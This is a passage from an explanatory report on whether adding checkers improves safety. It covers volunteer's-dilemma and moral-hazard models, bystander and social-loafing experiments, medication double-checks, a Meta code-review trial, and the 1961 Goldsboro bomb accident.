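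Correcting the mistaken belief can also help distinguish a coverage gap from loafing. If the problem in the Milstar case was a coverage gap, one of the groups should arrange a test once they are all told that nobody is testing the tape. Someone who is loafing already has the right information, so a manager would have to change something else to get more work out of that person, such as whether anyone can see each person's results.

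Real cases can contain both. Leveson suggests that the engineer who signed off the Milstar constants may have taken less care because he didn't know that nothing after him would catch a mistake. That would be reduced effort caused by a false belief. Comparing his sign-offs with those of engineers who knew theirs was the last check could test for this. Without that evidence, the difficulty of checking one long list of numbers against another in a different format is enough to explain the slip.

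An accident can also involve obvious slackness that did not cause it. The AWACS instructor who had left to nap testified that he had seen helicopters fly deep into the zone before, and that he had not thought it necessary to teach new crews the code names they could have used to work out where a helicopter was heading. Leveson doubts that his being at his post would have changed what happened, because much of what the crew did wrong that morning was normal practice.

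## When does rational checking get worse as checkers are added?

The Milstar groups left a gap because they misunderstood one another's work. Checking can also get worse when everyone understands the arrangement but would rather do less. Sagan's guard calculation assumes this slackening, while economists have tried to derive it. They assume each checker dislikes effort and has a stake in the outcome, then work out what a selfish person would do. Depending on the details, extra checkers can make failure more likely, less likely, or exactly as likely as before.

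### Waiting for someone else to act

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one person's action is enough for everybody. Suppose that *n* people see a warning light and any of them could ring the control room. If at least one person rings, everyone gains a benefit *b*. Each person who rings loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. They all decide at the same time, without talking.

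Someone alone would always ring. A group would also be fine if its members knew which of them was going to do it, because that person would have no reason to stop and the others would have no reason to join in. But nothing in the game picks that person out. If all of them are alike and reason alike, each holds back with the same probability, *s*, and a person will only leave her choice to chance if ringing and holding back are equally good for her. Ringing costs *c* for certain. Holding back loses her *b* if everyone else holds back too. So

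*s*ⁿ⁻¹ × *b* = *c*

which means that the chance of all the others holding back is *c*/*b*, however many others there are. The chance that nobody at all rings is this figure multiplied by her own *s*, which comes to

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

Suppose the burden of calling is a tenth of the benefit. With two people, each holds back 10 per cent of the time, and nobody calls in 1 per cent of cases. With five, each holds back 56 per cent of the time, and the chance of no call is 5.6 per cent. That chance rises to 7.7 per cent with ten people and approaches 10 per cent as the group grows. Each person is less likely to act in a larger group, and the decline is steep enough to outweigh the extra people.

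The people in the game are no worse off for this than someone acting alone. Each can still expect *b* − *c*, because the effort they save exactly makes up for the extra failures. In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) let people have different costs that only they know, and found that the average member always gains from a larger group, even where the group is less likely to succeed. Airline passengers, however, are worse off when inspections fail more often, because they bear the failures and don't benefit from the effort the inspectors save.

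Experiments support the prediction that people volunteer less often in larger groups, but not the prediction that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often as groups grew, but groups with no volunteer became rarer. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people play once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group gained 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, 31 per cent of people in groups of three volunteered, almost exactly as the theory predicts. In groups of 15 at that cost, the theory predicts that only about 5 per cent of people will volunteer and that nearly half of the groups will have no volunteer. In the experiment, 20 per cent volunteered, and all 16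 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer.

Large groups don't need much irrationality to succeed. If 5 per cent of people volunteer by mistake or on a whim, a group of a hundred will have a volunteer more than 99 per cent of the time. Goeree and colleagues explain their results with random variation of this kind. The 2025 paper *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* shows that even in theory, a larger group can be more likely to act if volunteers share the burden and make the job easier for one another, and the burden is small enough.

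These results are evidence against the idea that a crowd of checkers will usually leave a simple job undone. They are less informative about inspection, because a volunteer in the game always succeeds, while an inspector can look for a fault and still miss it. How often she misses it depends on how hard she looks.

### Choosing how carefully to look

In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Lian Cheng models *n* checkers who each choose their own miss rate, *p*, and miss faults independently. A fault is present with probability *f*. If every checker misses it, the system fails and each checker incurs a penalty *B*. Checking takes effort *c*(*p*), which is zero for someone who misses everything and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

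If each of her colleagues has a miss rate of *r*, a checker's expected loss is

*f* × *p* × *r*ⁿ⁻¹ × *B* + *c*(*p*)

She lowers *p* until a little more care would cost as much as it saves. The saving, per unit of *p*, is *f* × *r*ⁿ⁻¹ × *B*, the chance that everything depends on her multiplied by the penalty. The cost is −*c*′(*p*), where *c*′(*p*) is the slope of the cost curve (it is negative, because a higher miss rate means less work). All the checkers are alike, so in equilibrium *r* equals *p*, and

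*f* × *p*ⁿ⁻¹ × *B* = −*c*′(*p*)

Another checker makes the left side smaller, since *p* is less than 1. Everyone's effort is now less likely to matter, so everyone lets her miss rate rise. To find out whether the whole team does better or worse, multiply both sides by *p* and divide by *B*:

*f* × *p*ⁿ = −*p* × *c*′(*p*) / *B*

The left side is the chance that the system fails. On the right, *n* has disappeared, so the size of the team matters only through its effect on *p*. Since adding checkers always raises *p*, it makes the system safer only if −*p* × *c*′(*p*) falls as *p* rises. For that, the slope has to shrink faster, in percentage terms, than the miss rate grows. Writing *c*″(*p*) for the rate at which the slope changes, the condition is

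−*p* × *c*″(*p*) / *c*′(*p*) > 1

Economists call the left side an elasticity. When it is high, a checker who becomes slightly less careful soon finds extra care much easier, so she cuts back less than she would if it were low.

Cheng's paper contains no worked examples, so the cost curves and figures below are this report's own illustrations. In them, a fault is certain (*f* = 1) and *B* is 100.

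The first example is a cost of −*k* ln *p*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* sets how costly effort is. Each halving of the miss rate then takes the same amount of work, as it would if every fresh read-through caught half of the remaining faults. The elasticity is exactly 1, and the chance of failure is *k*/*B* however many checkers there are. With *k* = 1, a lone checker misses 1 per cent of faults, two checkers miss 10 per cent each, and five miss 40 per cent each, but the share that gets past the whole team is always 1 per cent. The team shares the same total work that a lone checker would do, so paying for more checkers makes each one's job easier but doesn't improve safety.

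Adding *km*(1 − *p*) to that cost, with *m* = 1, lowers the elasticity below 1, and larger teams do worse. The added term could represent the work of writing up and arguing about each fault a checker catches, since 1 − *p* is the share caught. The last column of the table uses a different curve, *k*(1/*p* − 1) with *k* = 0.01, in which each halving of the miss rate takes twice as much work as the one before. Its elasticity is 2, and larger teams do better.

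| Checkers | Failures when each halving costs the same | Failures when each catch also costs something | Failures when each halving costs twice the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.22% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.02% |

Even in the last column, free riding removes most of the benefit that engineers would expect. Two independent machines that each miss 1 per cent would together let through 0.01 per cent, about a twentieth of what the two people let through. But the harm in the middle column is mild. Going from one checker to ten raises failures by about two-thirds, far short of the collapse in Sagan's table.

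### Easy faults and hard ones

Cheng offers no evidence about which curve real checkers face, but a closely related model suggests where to look for it. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) studies voters who can each spend effort looking for a fact and who share whatever they find with their contacts. More contacts mean more people looking, but less reason for each to look.

Whether more connections help depends on how a searcher's chance of success changes as she keeps searching. Some facts, such as how a politician voted, tend to turn up early or not at all, and a better-connected public ends up better informed about them. But more connections leave people less informed about facts that tend to turn up only after a lot of work, such as whether the politician is corrupt. If the chance of success per unit of effort stays constant, the two effects cancel, which is the logarithmic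 case again.

This suggests that extra checkers in an inspection are most useful for faults that a new reviewer would notice quickly. They are most likely to do harm when a reviewer has to understand a complicated system before she can find anything, because everyone is tempted to leave that work to somebody else. Yet the hard faults are often the reason for adding a reviewer.

Failures in Cheng's model also depend on how scarce the checkers' time is. With the logarithmic cost, failures are *k*/*B*, so doubling the cost of effort doubles the failures. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who decide which AI drafts to check carefully. When the queue gets longer, each careful check delays more work, so even unbiased and diligent reviewers check only the riskier-looking drafts. Busy periods often bring harder cases too, in which case reviewers become more selective just when more of the drafts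 need checking. An organisation that adds a second review without adding staff could cause the same problem, because each reviewer would have more to read.

### Weakest links, best shots and total effort

Cheng's checkers all look for the same fault, but people in a layered system often do different jobs. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* takes three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied in 1983 and applies them to computer systems. It illustrates them with a city's defences. In the total effort case, everyone builds the same wall, and its strength depends on their combined work. In the weakest link case, each person builds a stretch of wall, and the enemy attacks at the lowest point. In the best shot case, there are several walls, and only the highest one matters.

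The weakest-link case applies when guards each watch a different section of a perimeter fence, and it also applies to the chain of steps that the AWACS crew needed to complete to warn the F-15s. Free riding isn't much of a problem here, because nobody can make up for a colleague who slacks off. If the guards are all alike, Varian finds that they choose the level of effort that is best for the group, whatever its size. But a guard has no reason to do more than his least careful colleague, so the whole group may settle at a low level. When people differ, the person with the least to gain from effort, relative to how burdensome they find it, sets the level for everybody. Each new recruit might be that person, so these systems tend to become less reliable as they grow.

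When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, adding identical people to Varian's model of selfish agents doesn't change the total effort, though the best total for the group rises as more people benefit. When people differ, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high ratio, so reliability tends to rise.

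The same happens with the best shot, where only the keenest person contributes. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, make a similar distinction in military planning between systems where commanders need only the best result and those where they can use all the results together. A communications network is a best-shot system because a message has to arrive by only one of several routes. The German air force's defence of cities in the Second World War was the other kind, because fighters and anti-aircraft guns each added to what the other achieved.

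Parallel inspection needs only one catch, but it is a best-shot system only if the inspectors share all their blind spots, so that only the most careful one's work counts. If their misses are independent, their miss rates multiply, so the logarithms of those rates add. Cheng's logarithmic case is therefore a total-effort system, which is why its failure rate stays constant. Many real teams probably fall between these two cases.

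One person's action is enough in both Varian's best-shot model and Diekmann's model, but Varian's result seems more encouraging because he assumes the group has settled on who does the work. In Diekmann's symmetric equilibrium, each person has to guess whether someone else will act.

### Sharing the blame

Cheng assumes that every checker bears the full penalty *B* when the system fails, so the total penalty for a team of five is five times that for a lone checker. This assumption favours larger teams. Under it, with the logarithmic cost, the failure rate does not change as checkers are added. If the checkers instead divide a fixed penalty of 100 equally, failures rise from 1 per cent with one checker to 5 per cent with five, because each of the five has only 20 to lose.

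This is an example of a more general problem that Holmström (1982) described in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. "Moral hazard" means that someone takes less care because others bear part of the cost and cannot see what she does. Imagine five inspectors who share equally whatever their work saves the company. One of them could save £100 by checking for another hour, and she values an hour of free time at £40. The five would gain overall from the extra hour, but her share of the saving is only £20, so she goes home. Rasmusen (1987) explains in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that someone who shirks gets the whole benefit of doing less, while everyone shares the loss.

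A cleverer way of dividing the money doesn't help. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmström's proof, explains why. The company sees only the total, so it can't tell who caused a £100 fall. To make each of the five bear the full loss, it would have to cut everyone's pay by £100, or £500 in all. But a rule that only divides up what the team earns can't cut total pay by more than the £100 lost.

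Holmström's solution is to make the team lose more than the damage that shirking causes. For example, each member could receive a fixed payment if the team reaches the efficient level of output and nothing if it falls short. Anyone who shirked would then lose her whole payment. Rasmusen points out that if the team missed the target, its members would want to cancel the contract and share what they had produced. They could promise the forfeited money to an outsider, who would enforce the contract, but the outsider would then profit from their failure. The penalty also doesn't guarantee effort, because someone who expects a colleague to fall short will lose her payment anyway and may as well stop working too.

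Rasmusen shows that random punishments can work without any outsider if people dislike risk enough and have enough to lose. A "scapegoat" contract fines one member, chosen by lot, and gives the money to the rest. A "massacre" contract fines all but one member. The massacre contract works in more situations because it is a bigger gamble, which people who dislike risk will work harder to avoid. Nuclear plants seem unlikely to adopt either contract.

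These contracts also rely on output depending only on effort, but accidents depend partly on luck. A group penalty for accidents would seldom be imposed, even on careless teams, and when it was, the team might have done nothing wrong.

### Watching each checker

Penalties for individual misses are much more powerful, at least in Cheng's model. Suppose the logarithmic cost and the group penalty of 100 stay the same, but each checker also receives a penalty of 10 whenever she misses a fault, even if a colleague catches it. With one checker, failures barely change, from 1 per cent to 0.9. With two they fall to 0.4 per cent, and with five to about 0.001 per cent. (These figures are also calculated for this report.) Colleagues make the group penalty unlikely but do not reduce the personal one, so each of the five still catches about 90 per cent of faults, and adding checkers again makes failures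 rarer, as the engineers' multiplication implies.

Somebody has to know what each checker missed. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) argues that a new piece of information is worth measuring only if it reveals more about what the person did. In his example of burglary insurance, if precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes, the policyholder should pay the same amount for any break-in, whatever the loss. By the same reasoning, the cost of an accident may reveal very little about how carefully an inspector looked, while a record of what she examined could reveal a lot.

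*Monitoring Teams* notes that in some models, including Holmström's when people don't mind risk, an employer who sees only the team's result can do as well as one who sees each person's contribution. But the penalties or rewards tied to that result must be large enough to motivate each person, and few inspectors could cover the cost of a crashed airliner.

Holmström now thinks that companies should usually avoid strong personal incentives, and cites Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. An inspector paid a bonus for every fault she reports might fill her reports with trivial ones. Comparing inspectors can also discourage them from helping each other.

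### What self-interest leaves out

Many real people are less willing to let a colleague do the work than these models assume. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put people in groups of two to eight and gave all but one of them $10. Any of the others could give up $1 or $4 to help the unlucky member, and only the first to volunteer had to pay. Between 15 and 36 per cent volunteered at the first instant, though waiting would have given someone else the chance to pay. The share was highest when helping was cheap and the group would learn who had helped.

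If 15 per cent of inspectors were like this, a team of ten would have about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one. At 36 per cent, the chance would be about 99 per cent. This helps explain why large groups did so well in the volunteer experiments. However, wanting to be the one who gives a stranger a few dollars is quite different from the professional duty that keeps an inspector careful through a long shift. One eager person also doesn't help much in a weakest-link system, where everybody has to do their part.

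In the models, each check is also a single encounter between strangers. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) lists repeated dealings as a standard remedy for shirking, along with an outsider who can reward or punish the whole group. Colleagues who work together for years can stop covering for someone who shirks. But they have to notice the shirking first, which may take a long time if faults are rare. People who know each other well can also agree to overlook one another's shortcuts.

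Finally, Diekmann's and Cheng's checkers cannot communicate. If one of the people watching the warning light could say "I'll ring", the dilemma would disappear. Seeing what others do helps less. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for someone to volunteer, and the round ended as soon as anyone did. Someone volunteered in about 84 per cent of groups, but in two-thirds of those the volunteer waited until the last moments.

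When one checker follows another, letting the second see how much the first has done can make the system less safe. Take two checkers with the logarithmic cost and *k* = 1, and suppose she would lose 100 from a failure and he would lose 50. If they choose at the same time, she does all the work and 1 per cent of faults get through. If she goes first and he can see how much she has done, she does better by doing nothing. He then checks only until 2 per cent get through, which gives her an average loss of 2, compared with about 5.6 in effort and remaining risk if she did the job herself. She would do it herself only if she stood to lose nearly seven times as much as he did. If he goes first, he leaves everything to her and 1 per cent of faults still get through. For total-effort systems, Varian therefore advises putting the person with less to gain from preventing failures first.

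## Do people check less carefully when others are checking too?

Economic models alone can't settle whether an extra checker helps, but psychologists have tried to find out how people behave. One of their best-known experiments involved a medical emergency rather than an inspection, and nobody in particular had the job of handling it.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put New York University students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other speakers were all recordings. One mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and ask for help. The intercom carried only one voice at a time, so the student could not find out what the other listeners were doing. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

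Of the 13 students who thought they alone could hear the victim, 85 per cent reported the seizure before his voice cut out, about two minutes after he began to speak. That fell to 62 per cent among the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent among the 13 who thought four others were. The average response times for the three groups were 52, 93 and 166 seconds.

When the experimenter came in after six minutes, many of the students who had stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still torn about what to do and had never decided to do nothing. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this hadn't affected their own behaviour. If they were sincere, people may be poor judges of how much other people's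 presence affects them.

### One bystander's chance and the victim's chance

Sagan's formula for guards, 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that at least one of *n* bystanders helps, where *P* is each one's probability of helping by a given moment. In a larger group *P* is lower but *n* is higher, so the victim's chance of getting help can rise or fall. In the seizure experiment the two effects almost cancelled. By the time the voice cut out, the victim would have had about an 85 per cent chance of help whether there were one, two or five bystanders. Cheng's model predicts this result with a logarithmic cost of effort, though with samples this small the close match is partly luck. The group of five is also hypothetical, because only one real student took part in each session.

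In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 public surveillance clips of real conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 91 per cent of the clips, at least one bystander tried to calm things down, for example by stepping between the antagonists or pulling one away. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by about 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6. Many people remember bystander research as showing instead that a crowd won't help. The press reported that 38 people had watched Kitty Genovese's murder without doing anything, but later researchers have questioned that account.

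This is compatible with the seizure experiment. In the average clip, just under four of about 16 bystanders intervened, so most people did nothing even though the victim usually got help. Philpot and colleagues say they did not test whether each person was less likely to help in a crowd. Fights that draw a crowd may also differ in other ways. The researchers counted everyone except the two main antagonists as a bystander, which would include any friends of the antagonists, who have more reason to step in.

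Bystanders at a street fight can see whether anyone has stepped in, and a person who notices that nobody has can decide to do so herself. The students on the intercom couldn't do this, and neither can an inspector who doesn't know how carefully her colleague checked. However, Philpot and colleagues cite a 2008 reanalysis of older experiments by Stalder, which found that larger groups were more likely to provide help even when the bystanders were in separate places.

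### Loafing on shared tasks

Inspectors are already at work, so they choose how hard to try rather than whether to get involved, as bystanders do. In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled 78 studies comparing people's effort in groups and alone. People put less effort into collective tasks than into individual ones. The average difference was moderate, at a little under half a standard deviation, which means that the typical person in a group tried less hard than about two-thirds of the people working alone.

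The effect varied a good deal. People loafed less when somebody could evaluate their individual contributions, when the task meant something to them, and when they expected their colleagues to do badly. Karau and Williams argue that people work hard on a shared task only as far as they expect their effort to bring about something they value. Cymek and colleagues apply this explanation to checking, and Cheng assumes something similar about her inspectors. But many of the pooled studies used tasks such as shouting or thinking up ideas, in which every contribution adds to the total. In an inspection, one person's catch can make another's unnecessary, which might increase loafing, though the risk that a missed fault will hurt someone might reduce it.

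### The Berlin control room

The Berlin experiment with the simulated chemical plant is much closer to inspection. Cymek and colleagues had participants, nearly all of them students, do three jobs at once: order chemicals by doing timed mental arithmetic, exchange coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order, and check the decisions of an automated system that ran the reaction chambers. To check a decision fully, a participant had to click on two readings. The decision disappeared if she did not start within five seconds, so every check competed with her other work.

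Participants with a partner shared only the task of checking. The researchers introduced the partners, then seated them on either side of a partition and told them not to talk. Neither partner would get an alert if the other caught an error.

People with a partner made about a quarter fewer full checks than people working alone, and two partners together did not cover significantly more decisions than one person. The result for pairs is particularly imprecise because the 18 people formed only nine pairs.

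The difference grew during the session. People working alone gradually checked a little more, perhaps because practice made it easier, while those with a partner checked a little less. Pairs covered more than lone monitors in the first two of the twelve four-minute blocks, but barely more in nearly all the later ones. The experiment lasted 48 minutes, so it can't show whether this decline would continue through a working shift or level off.

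In a questionnaire afterwards, participants with a partner recognised that they had shared responsibility for the checking. But their answers about how motivated and accountable they had felt did not differ significantly from those of people who worked alone. Like the students on the intercom, they either didn't notice that having a partner had changed their behaviour or didn't want to admit it.

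The automation never failed in this experiment, so the researchers could count checks but not caught failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that measured both. Some participants worked alone, and others had a partner and expected the researchers to evaluate only their joint result. Those with a partner made significantly fewer checks and found 25 per cent fewer failures. Two partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

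Whether a 25 per cent fall cancels the benefit of a second person depends on how well people perform alone. The table shows what would happen if the partners missed failures independently of each other.

| One person alone finds | Each partner finds (25% fewer) | The pair finds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 84% |
| 89% | 67% | 89% |
| 95% | 71% | 92% |

Two monitors who each check less carefully because they share the task still catch more failures than one careful monitor working alone, unless the lone monitor catches more than about 89 per cent. Above that rate, the lone monitor misses too few failures for a second person to make up for the reduced care. The break-even rate is lower if the two monitors tend to miss the same failures. Adding a second monitor is therefore most likely to do harm when the first already performs very well.

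A third group in the 2018 experiments had partners but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and as pairs they did better than one person. Since they had partners too, simple distraction is unlikely to explain why people check less with a partner. The result also agrees with Karau and Williams's finding about evaluation, and with Cheng's model, in which a personal penalty for each miss restores most of the value of extra checkers, although for the Berlin participants expecting feedback was enough without a penalty. However, they expected feedback on a single session, and nurses or plant operators who get it every month might come to ignore it.

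Cymek and colleagues describe two earlier experiments on a similar simulator, by Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey and colleagues (2013), in which people with a partner also checked less and were more likely to miss failures. Manzey worked on both and on the 2016 experiment, so they are not fully independent replications. Outside this group, Skitka and colleagues (2000) and Mosier and colleagues (2001) found that crews working with automation were not obviously better than individuals at avoiding errors. The 2000 study did not measure how much each person monitored, so its crews may have loafed, or they may have shared the same misplaced trust in the machine.

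### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. The second nurse usually checks after the first, so she can see at least some of what the first has done. In an independent double-check, the second nurse verifies the details without the first nurse's help. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as by reading out her own calculation of the dose.

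Independent checks can be rare in practice. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses completed one for about 93 per cent of them. But only 36 of the doses that required a double-check, or 1 per cent, received an independent one.

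Double-checking made little visible difference for those 3,563 doses. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Nurses had skipped the check or left it incomplete for only 231 doses, so the comparison group was small and may have included unusually hurried moments. The comparison is also weak evidence about loafing, because a nurse working under the policy would normally expect a colleague to check her work. If this expectation made her less careful, it could have affected both groups.

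The results were better where the check was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for these. Perhaps colleagues pay more attention when a nurse has chosen to ask for a check. More careful nurses may also ask more often, in which case the figure overstates the effect of checking, but it understates the effect if nurses asked mainly about difficult doses. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, which is a lot of time if most of them achieve little.

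Nurses can treat a second check as a formality for reasons other than loafing. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's units, calls the checks "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and staff to do them properly, and some considered them pointless for familiar medicines. One said of a dose that had not changed for three shifts that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In Cheng's terms, she thought the probability of a fault was close to zero. She wasn't relying on a colleague to catch a mistake, and she would probably have been just as relaxed if she were the only checker.

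Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found many practical obstacles to double-checking, including interruptions, crowded medication rooms and the lack of an available second nurse. They also mention that two nurses may each shift responsibility to the other, and that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one, but the support for these ideas is largely qualitative. The Berlin researchers counted plant operators' checks on the same task with and without a partner, but no study in the review did this for nurses.

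In simulations, staff have left double-checks incomplete or missed errors during them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, which tested staff on giving opioids safely, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double-check, though they spotted or avoided a median of six of the eight errors and hazards in the rest of the exercise. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the step containing the mistake but did not recognise it. More effort might not have caught those 14 errors, at least if the second nurse heard the wrong figure from her colleague before working out the right one.

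The number of errors a second checker catches can depend heavily on the instructions. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the US patient safety organisation ECRI, lists detection rates from 15 to 95 per cent. The lowest comes from a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, who tested whether a second nurse with a checklist would notice that a medicine was meant for a different patient. Nurses caught 15 per cent of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80 per cent with one that specifically prompted them to verify the patient's identity. Both groups were second checkers, so loafing is unlikely to explain the gap.

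Some trials have found clear benefits from a second person. Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned nurses in a simulated care scenario to single or double checks, and the nurses who double-checked found more errors, according to PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018). ACEP Now's *Cross-Checking Between Emergency Physicians Reduces Adverse Events* reports that systematic cross-checking between emergency doctors, who often manage patients alone, reduced medical errors in the randomised CHARMED trial. These results count against a general rule that two people are no better than one. They are also what one would expect if the second person checks carefully, which seems more likely in a trial set up to test the check than on a ward where it has been routine for years.

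The evidence is thin overall. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review by Zhao and colleagues, found 13 studies, ten of them observational, and rated only three as good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy.

### Naming a reviewer at Meta

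Software companies can run much larger experiments than hospitals. At Meta, an engineer who changes code needs at least one colleague to accept the change before it goes further. The engineer can request a review from a particular person or from a whole team. When the request goes to a team, each member may assume that a colleague will do the review.

Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested a remedy on 12,500 code authors, divided evenly into two groups. In one group, when an author sent a change only to a team, the software also assigned one person, chosen at random from the three reviewers it ranked most suitable. This cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6 per cent. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before, so they do not seem to have rushed. Changes that already had a named reviewer showed no significant delay,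 although one developer had worried that the assigned reviewers would neglect their other work.

Rigby and colleagues conclude that the bystander effect is real and that they had largely removed it. Their experiment supports this, but it made a specific person responsible for each code change and also used software to pick someone who was a good match. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from better matching. An earlier experiment at Meta suggests that matching was not the main reason. Review times did not change significantly when the company introduced a far more accurate system for recommending reviewers but left the choice to authors.

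The experiment also measured the speed of reviews, not their quality. A named reviewer may pick up a change sooner and still miss the same bugs. Because a change needs only one acceptance, the setup is closer to the volunteer's dilemma than to two inspectors who each look for faults. The experiment therefore does not show whether a second reviewer would make the first less careful.

### Pairs that do worse than one person

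Individual effort fell in the Berlin experiments, and in 2018 the drop cancelled the entire benefit of a second person. Cases where adding a checker left more faults undetected are much harder to find.

*Medical error in neonatal units* covers 89 Italian units that care for newborns. Among units where a second nurse checked only high-alert drugs, 71 per cent reported five or more errors a year, compared with 38 per cent where nobody made a second check. Where a second nurse checked the preparation of every drug, the figure was 27 per cent, though the difference between that and 38 per cent could easily be due to chance. These figures don't establish that a little double-checking is worse than none. The survey counted reported errors, so a large, busy unit that encourages its staff to report mistakes would have a high count however well its checks worked. A unit with many errors might also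 have introduced the checks in response.

The earlier Berlin experiments were more likely to show a pair doing worse than one person. Cymek and colleagues note that people working alone did so well in them that a pair had hardly any room to improve. By the arithmetic in the table, loafing is most likely to make a pair worse under those conditions. But neither study compared the combined results of two partners with the results of one person, so the question remains open. In hospitals, researchers would need to compare how many mistakes a nurse makes in preparing a dose when she expects a colleague to check it with how many she makes when she knows nobody will.

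The clearest harm in these studies is delay. In the seizure experiment, a lone bystander had about an even chance of going for help within 45 seconds, but none of the students who believed that four others were listening had moved by then. After the first minute, the victim was likely to get help however many people were listening. Such a short delay would matter little to an inspector with a week to find a crack, but it could matter a lot to an AWACS crew with a few minutes to warn two fighter pilots.

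## What do nuclear weapons accidents show about redundant safeguards?

Accidents involving the safety devices on nuclear weapons are a useful comparison with the nurses and plant operators in the last section, because people can become less careful when they have backup, but this can't happen to a device. The people who handle the weapons also check one another's work, and in 2007 a whole series of their checks failed over the same two days.

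### Four safeguards and one fall

On 24 January 1961, a US Air Force B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew died, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of nearly four megatons each fell out. Each bomb could explode only after several steps had occurred, and nearly all of those steps occurred on one of the bombs.

*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes the sequence from a 1987 review by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' arming and firing systems. A pin kept the bomb's electrical generator from working. It had to move sideways to come out, so a fall alone would not remove it. But the crew could pull the pin from the cockpit with a lanyard, and the wreckage pulled it as the aircraft twisted apart. When the bomb dropped away, a cable came out and the generator supplied power. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran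 and the batteries came on. At impact, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

The signal went no further because one more device, the ready-safe switch, was still set to safe. Changing that setting required a 28-volt signal from the cockpit, and nobody had sent one.

Parker Jones, who worked on weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo titled "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". According to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013), he counted four safety mechanisms. One was ineffective in the air and the aircraft's break-up had defeated two others, which left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" between the United States and a catastrophe. Jones concluded that the bomb wasn't safe enough for B-52s on airborne alert, the patrols that kept armed bombers in the sky, because an aircraft that breaks up is likely to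 release its bombs "in a near normal fashion".

Most of the steps in the sequence tested whether the bomb was falling. Those tests are good at preventing an explosion in a storage building or on a runway, but they are poor at distinguishing an accidental drop from a deliberate one.

Three years earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", citing the "four separate control mechanisms" that had to operate. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) also describes a 1958 briefing at which President Eisenhower heard that the probability "approaches zero". Such confidence can be wrong when one event disables several safeguards at once. To use invented figures, if each of four safeguards fails independently in one accident out of a hundred, all four fail in one out of 100 million. If the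 break-up of an aircraft always disables three of them, all four fail in one such accident out of a hundred.

### How close was it?

Some people read the accident differently than Jones did. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, one speaker says that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others can say that all but one switch operated. Both descriptions are accurate, since the last safeguard was there in case the others failed, and it held when they did.

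Some sceptics go further and argue that such a bomb is very hard to set off by accident, because its explosives must all fire at the same instant. Wellerstein answers that this argument applies to a knock or a fire, which might set off the explosives unevenly, but not to Goldsboro, where the bomb was going through its normal firing sequence.

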